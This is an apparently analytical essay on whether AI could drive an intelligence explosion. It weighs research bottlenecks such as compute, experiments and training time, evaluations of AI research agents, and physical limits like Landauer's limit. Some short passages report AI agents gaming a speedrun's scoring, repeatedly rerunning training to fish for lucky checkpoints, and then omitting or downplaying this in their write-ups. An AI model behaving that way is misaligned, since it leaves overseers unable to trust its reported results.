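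Some objections come from people who use AI at work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers several of them in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader wrote that he uses AI all day at work and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel concedes much of this. He has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive than their test scores suggest. His forecast therefore depends on AI gaining an ability it has not yet shown in the workplace, and experience with current tools can't show whether it will.

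Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog, has come to doubt that the argument over an intelligence explosion deserves so much attention. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he observes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears depends on whether one is close. When he introduced Naam's essay, he wrote that AI would probably be strongly superhuman in most respects soon even without an explosion. The table of doublings partly supports him, since with an r of 0.7 the first year still brought almost two years of progress.

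### Google DeepMind's measurements

The main evidence to set against Anthropic's comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing and organisational investment.

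The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This is not necessarily a reversal, because the term is broad. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve the next ones. That can happen on a large scale while progress stays on its old trend. The article also mentions a faster schedule of releases, but this does not show faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often.

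The two statements can both be true if research is getting harder. Suppose DeepMind's people and chips alone would have produced 20 percent less progress this year than last, because they had already made the easier improvements. If AI raised their productivity by 25 percent, the index would rise as fast as before. AI would then be a major factor in the company's progress, and the company would correctly report no speed-up. Naam similarly suggests that laboratories may need better AI just to maintain their pace. We would give the October report more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark, since the report rests on measurements and the remark comes from an interview. But the index could be steady either because the loop is weak or because rising difficulty is offsetting a large contribution from it.

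## Experiments and training time as brakes on AI research

A laboratory can have more AI researchers than it can use and still progress slowly, because their ideas can't be tested until computers are available. Researchers can't reliably tell by thought alone whether a change to a neural network will improve it. They have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how thinking and computing depend on each other, since researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work, and computing is only useful if researchers think of experiments worth running.

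Suppose 1,000 researchers share 100,000 chips, and a useful test takes 100 chips for a week. They can run 1,000 tests a week. If a million AI researchers replace them, the laboratory can still run only 1,000 tests a week. The extra researchers help only if they design better tests or tests that need fewer chips or less time.

Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. A thousand times as much labour then makes progress about 45 times as fast on the same chips. In this equation, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is exactly 1. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weight, a thousand times as much labour would less than double the pace.

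Tadepalli applies the equation to the recent speed-up at Anthropic, 80 percent of which METR attributed to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing too. With the exponents above, doubling both inputs doubles the pace, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the increase. AI's share of the speed-up is then 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent. Tadepalli also gets a share below half, and says that this doesn't depend on the exact equation. Because Anthropic could add chips, its speed-up is a poor guide to what would happen at a laboratory that can't.

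### Measuring σ at AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending. In their model, a σ below 1 makes an explosion with fixed computing power implausible, because it would require returns so strong that human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

The estimate relies on prices. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, as far as one can replace the other:

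$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

Here $K$ is research computing, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of computing. If wages double relative to the price of computing, the company will use $2^{\sigma}$ times as much computing per employee. That is 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, and 4 times as much if σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They then estimated σ in two ways. The first counts research computing directly. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company can afford, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses for training. These are the results, with some of their checks:

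| Data | σ, counting computing | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of the price of computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |

On the first count, computing and thinking replace each other easily, and a software explosion is possible. On the second, they hardly replace each other at all. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

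The two counts disagree because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, so that one full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the same period, a company raises computing's share of its research budget from 50 to 80 percent. Someone who counts computing will conclude that it can replace staff, because the company shifted its spending toward computing as the price fell. But if they count experiments instead, they will conclude that staff can't replace experiments, because the share rose as each experiment became more expensive.

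Neither estimate is secure. If the first were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should not change σ, but it clearly does. The second has a worse problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption determines the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The staff numbers also include people who do no research.

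Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the threshold. That value would constrain research effort only loosely in practice, since with equal weights effort could still grow about 300-fold before reaching the cap. The companies could provide much better data. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the case for making this data public.

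The two estimates do show how much depends on the size of the experiments that research needs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. This alone would not change σ, but AI that keeps getting better at learning from small experiments would have the same effect as a growing supply of large ones.

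### Asking the researchers

The eightfold initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation comes from 900 times as much thinking on the same chips. Besides the survey of five researchers, they draw on interviews for *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers expected to progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power.

The researchers' estimate that a tenth of the computing would slow progress by 40 percent is surprisingly low, since Greenblatt's equation gives 65 percent. If the researchers are right, and every further tenfold cut reduces the pace by another 40 percent, someone with a 900th of the computing still works at 22 percent of the old pace. Nine hundred such researchers would together do about 200 times as much as one researcher does now, if none of them duplicated each other's work. With some further assumptions, *AI 2027* arrives at a speed-up of 21.

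The extrapolation is the weak point. A researcher with a tenth of the usual computing power can drop the least promising experiments and shrink the others, but after two such cuts there may be nothing left to drop. The interviewers did not ask about working with a 900th of the usual computing power. People may also misjudge how they would work under conditions they have never faced.

*AI 2027* also estimates the gain from particular improvements, such as smaller experiments and better priorities, while allowing for limited computing. It estimates a 5-fold speed-up for AI that matches the best human programmers and a 417-fold speed-up for AI that surpasses the best human researchers. By these estimates, most of the gain comes from better judgement about research and little from faster programming.

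Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have approached the question from the opposite direction by imagining a laboratory with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Even if progress there would be much slower, it does not follow that 900 times more thinking would speed research up greatly if σ is below 1. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting the thinking to a 900th makes research about 450 times slower, while multiplying it by 900 makes research only twice as fast.

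### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are informative only if their results carry over to large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important results carry over badly. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of 2, and all the tested ones together came to less than 10. Untested improvements added less than another factor of 10, so all these improvements could account for a gain of less than 100 at small scale.

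Much of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. The biggest was the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. They extrapolate that its advantage was about 77 times at the scale of computing used in 2017. At the scale of 2023, they can account for a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency, including a factor of 352 from the transformer.

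This creates a problem for a laboratory that relies on cheap tests. Suppose method A doubles efficiency at any scale, while the gain from method B doubles with every tenfold increase in computing:

| Size of the experiment | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 of full size | 2 | 0.55 |
| 1/1,000 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1/100 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Full size | 2 | 8.8 |

A laboratory that tests everything at a thousandth of full size will choose A and discard B, the better method. If it tests at two small sizes instead, it will notice that B's gain grows with size and can extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues did this with models of fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), and the difference between the two designs was already visible.

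Extrapolation can also go wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing between a bigger model and more training data. They had derived it partly from models that were too small, and it allotted too little to data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it with the "Chinchilla" rule (named after one of their models), under which model size and data grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results over the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, and the difference wastes much computing only in larger models.

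Another weakness of small tests is that gains measured separately can overlap. Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain, because they partly do the same job. An AI that tested thousands of changes one at a time would therefore overestimate their combined effect.

The findings also affect estimates of r, the returns to software research. The computing used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from old methods working better on bigger machines. That part stops if hardware is fixed. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying r by 9/16, or 0.56. If progress at a fixed scale was a factor of 100 when the overall figure was 22,000, the ratio in doublings is 0.46. Using 0.46 instead of 0.56 would lower their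 median r from 1.2 to just below 1. We put little weight on this result because the factor of 100 applies to small models, and a laboratory in an intelligence explosion would have very large machines on which scale-dependent methods work well. However, it would have to find those methods with a limited number of large experiments.

### Getting more from each experiment

Better use of existing chips could offset some of these limits. Suppose programming errors ruin three experiments in ten, and only one idea in 20 works. An AI that writes flawless code would make research about 1.4 times as productive. If it could also reject half of the bad ideas in advance without losing any good ones, each success would take about 10 tests instead of 20. Together these changes would make research 2.7 times as productive, and running each test at a tenth of the size would raise that to 27 times.

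Most of these savings can happen only once. After a laboratory eliminates its errors, it has none left to remove, and if one idea in 20 works, perfect foresight can reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of 20. These savings make a large initial jump plausible, but they can't keep an explosion going for long. Shrinking experiments can produce savings for longer, because a more efficient training method reduces the compute needed to test its successors. Forethought's report on software explosions relies on this effect. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same quality. But this doesn't help with experiments at the scale of the largest models if each new generation uses up the gain.

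Davidson and Houlden have a good reply to the concern about the largest experiments. Over the past decade, companies bought far more computing but also trained far larger models, so the number of full-size experiments they could run didn't rise much, yet software still improved quickly. If the number of full-size experiments is what matters, freezing the supply of chips would slow software progress less than it seems.

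Some research also needs very little computing. *nanoGPT speedrun* is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, original research on its code in 2024 produced a new optimiser, Muon, which cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar advance by an AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable, which cut the human record for training an image classifier from 1.98 seconds to 1.83. The model also gamed the scoring, and people had to do a lot of regrading to find the real improvement. When a test takes two seconds, the supply of chips hardly limits how many ideas an AI can try, but most of what makes a frontier model good takes much longer to test.

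### Waiting for training runs

Even a proven idea has to be built into a working model, and training a new model from scratch can take months. On the median path of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software doubles about every 11 days at first. A three-month training run would span about eight doublings, so the new model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

Some improvements avoid this wait. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, give it better tools and instructions, or let it use more computation for each answer. They can also make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers less precisely or by sending easy tasks to a smaller model. OpenAI built o1, an early reasoning model, largely through work done after the initial training. Davidson and Houlden think that experiments are much less of a bottleneck for this work, but that its returns might diminish sharply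 as long as the underlying model stays the same.

The other reply is that training runs can get shorter. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five doublings of efficiency, it now takes six. The probability of fitting three years of progress into one year barely changes, at about 57 percent. Progress accelerates less, but it also slows down less later, because the laboratory can return to longer runs as the pace falls.

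This version leaves out the first and largest adjustment, because Davidson and Houlden treat the initial speed-up as already including training time. A laboratory that cuts its training runs from three months to 11 days on the same chips must train each model with an eighth of the computing. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, it loses about eleven months of progress. This loss happens only once, so long training runs look more like a delay at the start than a lasting limit on the loop. Runs can't keep getting shorter indefinitely, though, if Ord is right that each round has some minimum length.

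### How well AI uses an experiment budget

All the replies about better experiments assume AI with good judgement about research. Epoch AI tested that assumption. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The standard was SDPO, a method devised by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was too recent for the tested models to have seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, equal to one chip running for about four months, and had no internet access.

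GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure could generously be put at 35 percent, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied existing techniques. When the agents got stuck, they used chip time to repeat almost identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would have to check every result before building on it, which makes human time a bottleneck again.

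Having the right idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen SDPO in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after some bad results. Neither model matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when it was given the paper.

The test uses only one human method for comparison, SDPO, which Epoch AI picked because it had worked. Most human researchers with four months on one chip would not invent anything as good, so an AI that falls short of SDPO isn't necessarily worse than a typical researcher. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

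In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model is given unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 out of 6.

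The agents were held back by poor judgement about which experiments to run, not by chips or programming. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and did all the engineering themselves, although most of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Both finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused. They started with sensible and ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the first results were poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A laboratory staffed by such agents would learn less from its small experiments than human researchers do, and might discard the ideas that need a larger test.

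A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred approach to the question, knew that an AI had done the work. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the progress at leading companies needs open-ended research. If companies can make most of that progress by improving measurable scores step by step, AI could speed them up a great deal without being able to write a good paper.

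Newer models may already do better. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The two tests are therefore good evidence about why research had not taken off by mid-2026, but weak evidence about what happens once AI has better judgement.

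### Data and feedback from the real world

AI researchers could also run short of data or real-world experience for models to learn from. In the podcast episode, Davidson argues that neither shortage would stop a software explosion.

Language models have already learned from much of the internet, but AI can produce more data. For example, it can attempt a million mathematics problems and keep the solutions that a program confirms. Producing data this way takes chips away from experiments and training, which Davidson and Houlden list as one reason their simulation could be too optimistic. If a laboratory had to use half its research computing to make data, progress would be 27 percent slower according to Greenblatt's equation, or 65 percent slower if it had to use 90 percent. Either loss is smaller than the eightfold speed-up in the simulation, so a data shortage would have to get worse with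 each generation to stop the loop.

Feedback from the real world is harder to generate. It may take years to find out whether a business plan or a medical treatment works, however fast an AI thinks. AI could therefore become excellent at everything a laboratory can test and remain mediocre at much else. This may not matter for the software loop, which needs AI that is good at AI research. A laboratory can check much of that work inside its own data centre, so research could keep accelerating while AI was still bad at running a company.

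Good research also depends on choices that no quick test can grade, such as which question to pursue. AI might learn to grade these choices. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent's own AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If such reviews are reliable, developers could use them to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The agents also responded poorly to the criticism, mostly by adding caveats, and gave too much weight to an outside AI tool's favorable reviews of their early drafts.

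In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) reviews systems that already try to improve themselves. Some keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change. None has yet shown reliably accelerating improvement, and Wen counts the quality of feedback and the lack of independent checks among the main obstacles.

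## How far away the physical limits are

However well AI researchers use their chips, software and hardware can improve only so far. The S-curve flattens at some height, and that height determines how much an intelligence explosion could achieve in total. Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts, could not predict a chaotic system far ahead, and would lose a game that was unbalanced enough.
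- A given amount of energy and matter can support only so much intelligence. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same amount of computing.
- Training data lacks much of what people know, especially what they can't put into words or what depends on context.
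- The first AI in the chain may have some weakness that stops the improvement before any of these limits matter.

If intelligence explosions stop at a ceiling below the limits of intelligence itself, two that start from different kinds of AI could end at very different levels. Ord observes that people often assume an explosion would stop only at those limits, and so they picture its result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

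Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, puts numbers on the room for improvement:

| What improves | Possible gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | a trillion times | about 12 |
| Chips of today's kind | 200 times | about 2 |
| Chips of any conventional kind | 3 million times | about 6 |
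| Energy for chips, from sunlight on Earth | 300,000 times | about 5 |
| Energy for chips, from the sun's whole output | a further billion times | about 9 more |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Software alone could increase effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, software and chips together by 18, and all three by 23 on Earth or 32 using all of the sun's energy. Forethought's estimates don't account for regulation or diminishing returns, which could slow progress long before it reached any of these levels.

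### Room for better software

No law of physics gives the figure of 12 orders for software. Forethought reaches it by comparing AI with a human learner:

1. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, it performs about $10^{24}$ in its first thirty years.
2. Training an AI at the level of "GPT-6" takes $10^{29}$ operations. Forethought got this number in March 2025 by assuming that GPT-6 would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.
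3. If an operation is equally useful in both, the AI needs 100,000 times as many as the person, so software has at least 5 orders of room.
4. Learning could also become more efficient than it is in the brain, by perhaps 4 to 10 orders. The total is then 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The estimate of how much computing the brain does is weak. *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, which introduces a study of four estimation methods, warns against expecting robust results while neuroscientists understand so little about how the brain processes information. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that matching a lifetime's learning would take $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ operations on graphics chips. At the top of that range, the gap in step 3 shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to 3. The gap would also be 3 orders if the first AI able to take over AI research needed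 only $10^{27}$ operations to train.

There are good reasons to think learning could be more efficient than it is in the brain. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. They can share what they learn only through language. Evolution produced the brain by blind search, under biological constraints. But nobody has measured how much more efficient a learner without these handicaps could be. The range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude comes from guesses that Davidson collected in interviews.

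A reader of Davidson and Houlden added up their separate guesses and got an upper end of 14 orders of magnitude, instead of the 12 given in the text. Davidson agreed that he had made a mistake. He and Houlden had already cut their upper end to 10 because the total seemed extreme, so he reran the simulation with 16. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one year hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in ten years' worth rose by about ten percentage points.

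No one has seen software gains of this size. The largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI could confidently identify, at a fixed level of performance, was about 2 orders of magnitude. But the reader pointed out, and Davidson accepted, that there may be less room to cut the computing needed to reach an old level of performance than to reach a new level with the same computing. The reader also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had more room to improve because they started out much worse than anything evolution had produced.

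The engineer Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, expects much less room for software improvement. He points to video games, where programmers needed only a few years to get nearly all the performance out of each new console. He says no amount of cleverness will get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari. He has found potential for AI software to improve by perhaps a few orders of magnitude, and thinks developers will need much of that just to reach human level. One of his readers guessed that software could improve by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude before it needs better hardware.

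The Atari example shows that fixed hardware limits performance, but not how high that limit is for AI. Another reader asked why Einstein was so much more productive in science than an average person, even though he had no more computing power. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that among the 100 billion people who have ever lived, there is no sign of anyone 10 times as able as John von Neumann. This suggests a limit to what variation among human brains can produce, but it is much weaker evidence about learning methods that evolution never produced.

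### Landauer's limit

The estimate for chips has a firmer basis. Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit of information. Before the erasure, the bit can be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0, so the computer has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the number of possible states to fall overall, so the surroundings must gain at least as many, and they do this by absorbing heat. The minimum is

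$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per degree, and $T$ is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees, this comes to $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. One joule therefore pays for at most about $3\times10^{20}$ erasures.

To turn this into a limit on computing, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers uses 16 bits of input and, if the result has the same precision, produces 8 bits of output. Forethought counts 8 erasures for the lost bits and rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then $3\times10^{19}$ operations per joule. Chips in March 2025 performed about $10^{13}$, so energy efficiency could still improve by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

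Progress since then makes little difference. If the best chips at the end of 2026 do three times as many operations per joule, 6 orders of magnitude remain.

The assumption of 10 erasures matters more, and it is optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers has several hundred logic gates. If each gate erased one bit, the room for improvement would shrink to about 5 orders of magnitude, even before counting the energy used by memory and wiring. For chips like today's, Forethought uses an Epoch AI estimate that leaves only about 2 orders of magnitude.

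Cooling computers would not get around the limit. At a tenth of room temperature, each erasure gives off a tenth as much heat, but even a perfect refrigerator would need nine times that much energy to pump the heat back up to room temperature, which cancels the saving exactly.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate has lost the information about which. A reversible gate also passes its inputs through, so they can always be recovered from the output. A computer built from such gates could calculate an answer, copy it, and then run all its steps in reverse to clear its memory. It would only have to erase the bits that hold the copy. Physics sets no minimum energy for the other steps,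 so a reversible computer could in principle exceed the 6 orders of magnitude by a wide margin.

No one knows whether such a computer would be practical. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* lists the drawbacks: reversible circuits are slower, larger, more complicated and more sensitive to noise, and engineers have not worked out how to synchronize their parts. Cannell describes the field as roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Forethought mentions reversible computing but does not include any gains from it in its total.

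### Energy from the sun

More chips need more energy. Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that this share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000 times. Together, these increases could give AI about 300,000 times as much energy.

Three thousand times today's energy use is close to the most that Earth could supply. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the planet receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, so that much growth would take about a third of it, more than all the sunlight that falls on land. If people gave up only a hundredth as much, there would be room for 3 orders of magnitude of growth instead of 5. The further 9 orders come from the sun's total output, which is about two billion times the light that reaches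 Earth. Collecting it would take an enormous number of solar panels in space, but the figure is a physical limit that holds whether or not anyone could build them.

### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

Yudkowsky has written that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, and he took this as a sign of how far AI could surpass it. Cannell disagrees in *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the practical limit, he reasons, hardware could improve by another six orders after AI had matched the brain. That would take about two decades at the usual pace, and much less in an intelligence explosion. But if the brain is already close to the limit, an AI that matches it will have little room left for rapid improvement.

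He gives three reasons why a real computer can't get near Landauer's limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit at room temperature. Physicists use electronvolts to measure very small energies.

- A bit that holds only the minimum energy is useless, because random heat makes it wrong half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong 1 percent of the time, and high reliability takes about 1 electronvolt.
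- Wires use energy as well. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along and lose at least a minimal amount of energy every time. This predicts roughly the energy that the wires in real chips use.
- A synapse, the connection between two brain cells, does something like a multiplication with an analog signal, whose strength can vary continuously. To be as precise as an 8-bit number, the signal needs about 100,000 charged particles.

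By this estimate, the brain's wiring and its synapses each need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual use at 10 watts, which would be within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. He thinks graphics chips are also only one or two orders of magnitude from their own limit.

Converting the various estimates to energy per multiplication shows where the disagreement lies:

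| | Electronvolts per 8-bit operation |
|---|---|
| Landauer's limit with 10 erasures | 0.2 |
| Cannell's minimum for an analog multiplication | 6,000 |
| The brain, from Davidson's estimate | 125,000 |
| An AI chip of early 2025 | 620,000 |

The brain uses about 20 times Cannell's minimum energy but about 600,000 times Landauer's, so the dispute is mainly about whether the 6,000 electronvolts are a real barrier.

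*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, argues that the brain does not operate near the physical limits. Nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analog, and digital multiplication could need less than 0.32 electronvolts. Keeping a bit reliable does take more energy, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

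Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which lose all the energy in a bit when they erase it, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. With that restriction, his claim is about what engineers can build rather than what physics allows, which makes it much less secure. DaemonicSigil points out that superconductors, which carry current without losing energy, already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

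Cannell then helped to pay for a contest to test his claims. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, it drew over a hundred technical comments, and four critics won $150 each. One winner, spxtr, calculated the losses in a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. The cable could carry a bit using about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is $10^{-15}$ joules), compared with Cannell's theoretical minimum of about 10 femtojoules. This shows that Cannell's minimum is not a law of physics, but it doesn't show that chips can do as well, because such a cable is far too thick for a chip.

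Steven Byrnes, another winner, disputed the tile model. He argued that on a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole length almost simultaneously, so there is no chain of copies that each use energy. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it. He thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

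Two physicists interviewed by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. Jess Riedel called it very unlikely, and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert noted how much machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Michael Frank, whom the foundation also interviewed, was less sure. He said that some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible, and that we don't know enough to tell (*A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank*, 2020).

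Even if Cannell is right about conventional hardware, his argument does little to rule out a software explosion. A program that wastes most of its operations can improve a great deal without any change in the energy a chip needs for each operation. Cannell also thinks the brain's software is efficient, but he calls that argument "softer and less quantitative".

An AI also doesn't have to run on as little power as a brain. *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* summarises his claim as one about practical 10-watt computers. By Cannell's own figures, a computer that worked like the brain but ran a thousand times as fast would use about 10 kilowatts. It would do almost three years of thinking in a day, and its electricity would cost a dollar an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware would cost far more than the electricity, but being no more energy-efficient than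 the brain would clearly not limit an AI much.

### If the software ceiling is 4 orders away instead of 12

How much would it matter if the pessimists were right about software? We can rerun the earlier hand calculation, with returns to research that start at 1.2 and software progress that is eight times as fast at first, and change only the ceiling. Since software used to supply half of all progress, AI starts out improving at four times the recent overall pace. Progress is in years at the recent pace, which multiplied effective compute by ten each year:

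| Time since AI took over all research | Progress, ceiling at 4 orders | Progress, ceiling at 12 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 months | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 years | 3.2 years | 6.2 years |
| No time limit | 4 years | 12 years |

The low-ceiling and high-ceiling cases are nearly the same for the first few months. Their top speeds also differ little, reaching about 4.5 times the recent pace under the low ceiling and 5.5 times under the high one. A higher ceiling matters more if returns to research start well above 1.2, because progress then has longer to accelerate. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the theoretical top speed at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling roughly every day.

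The ceiling makes a much larger difference to where AI ends up. Forethought estimates that training GPT-4 used 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than training GPT-2, or about 7 including later improvements such as better prompting and tools. The best language models of GPT-2's time were barely coherent, while the best of GPT-4's time could answer questions fluently on almost any subject. Starting from AI that can already do all the work of AI research, four more orders of magnitude would be a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and twelve would be about two such steps. This comparison assumes each order of magnitude will keep adding about as much ability as it has so far, which no one can check in advance.

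A low software ceiling would not end growth either. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion slows after about 3 orders of magnitude, and that more and better chips drive a later explosion. It estimates that chips and energy on Earth would still have about 11 orders of magnitude of room to grow after software had reached its limit.

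## How fast chips and electric power can be added

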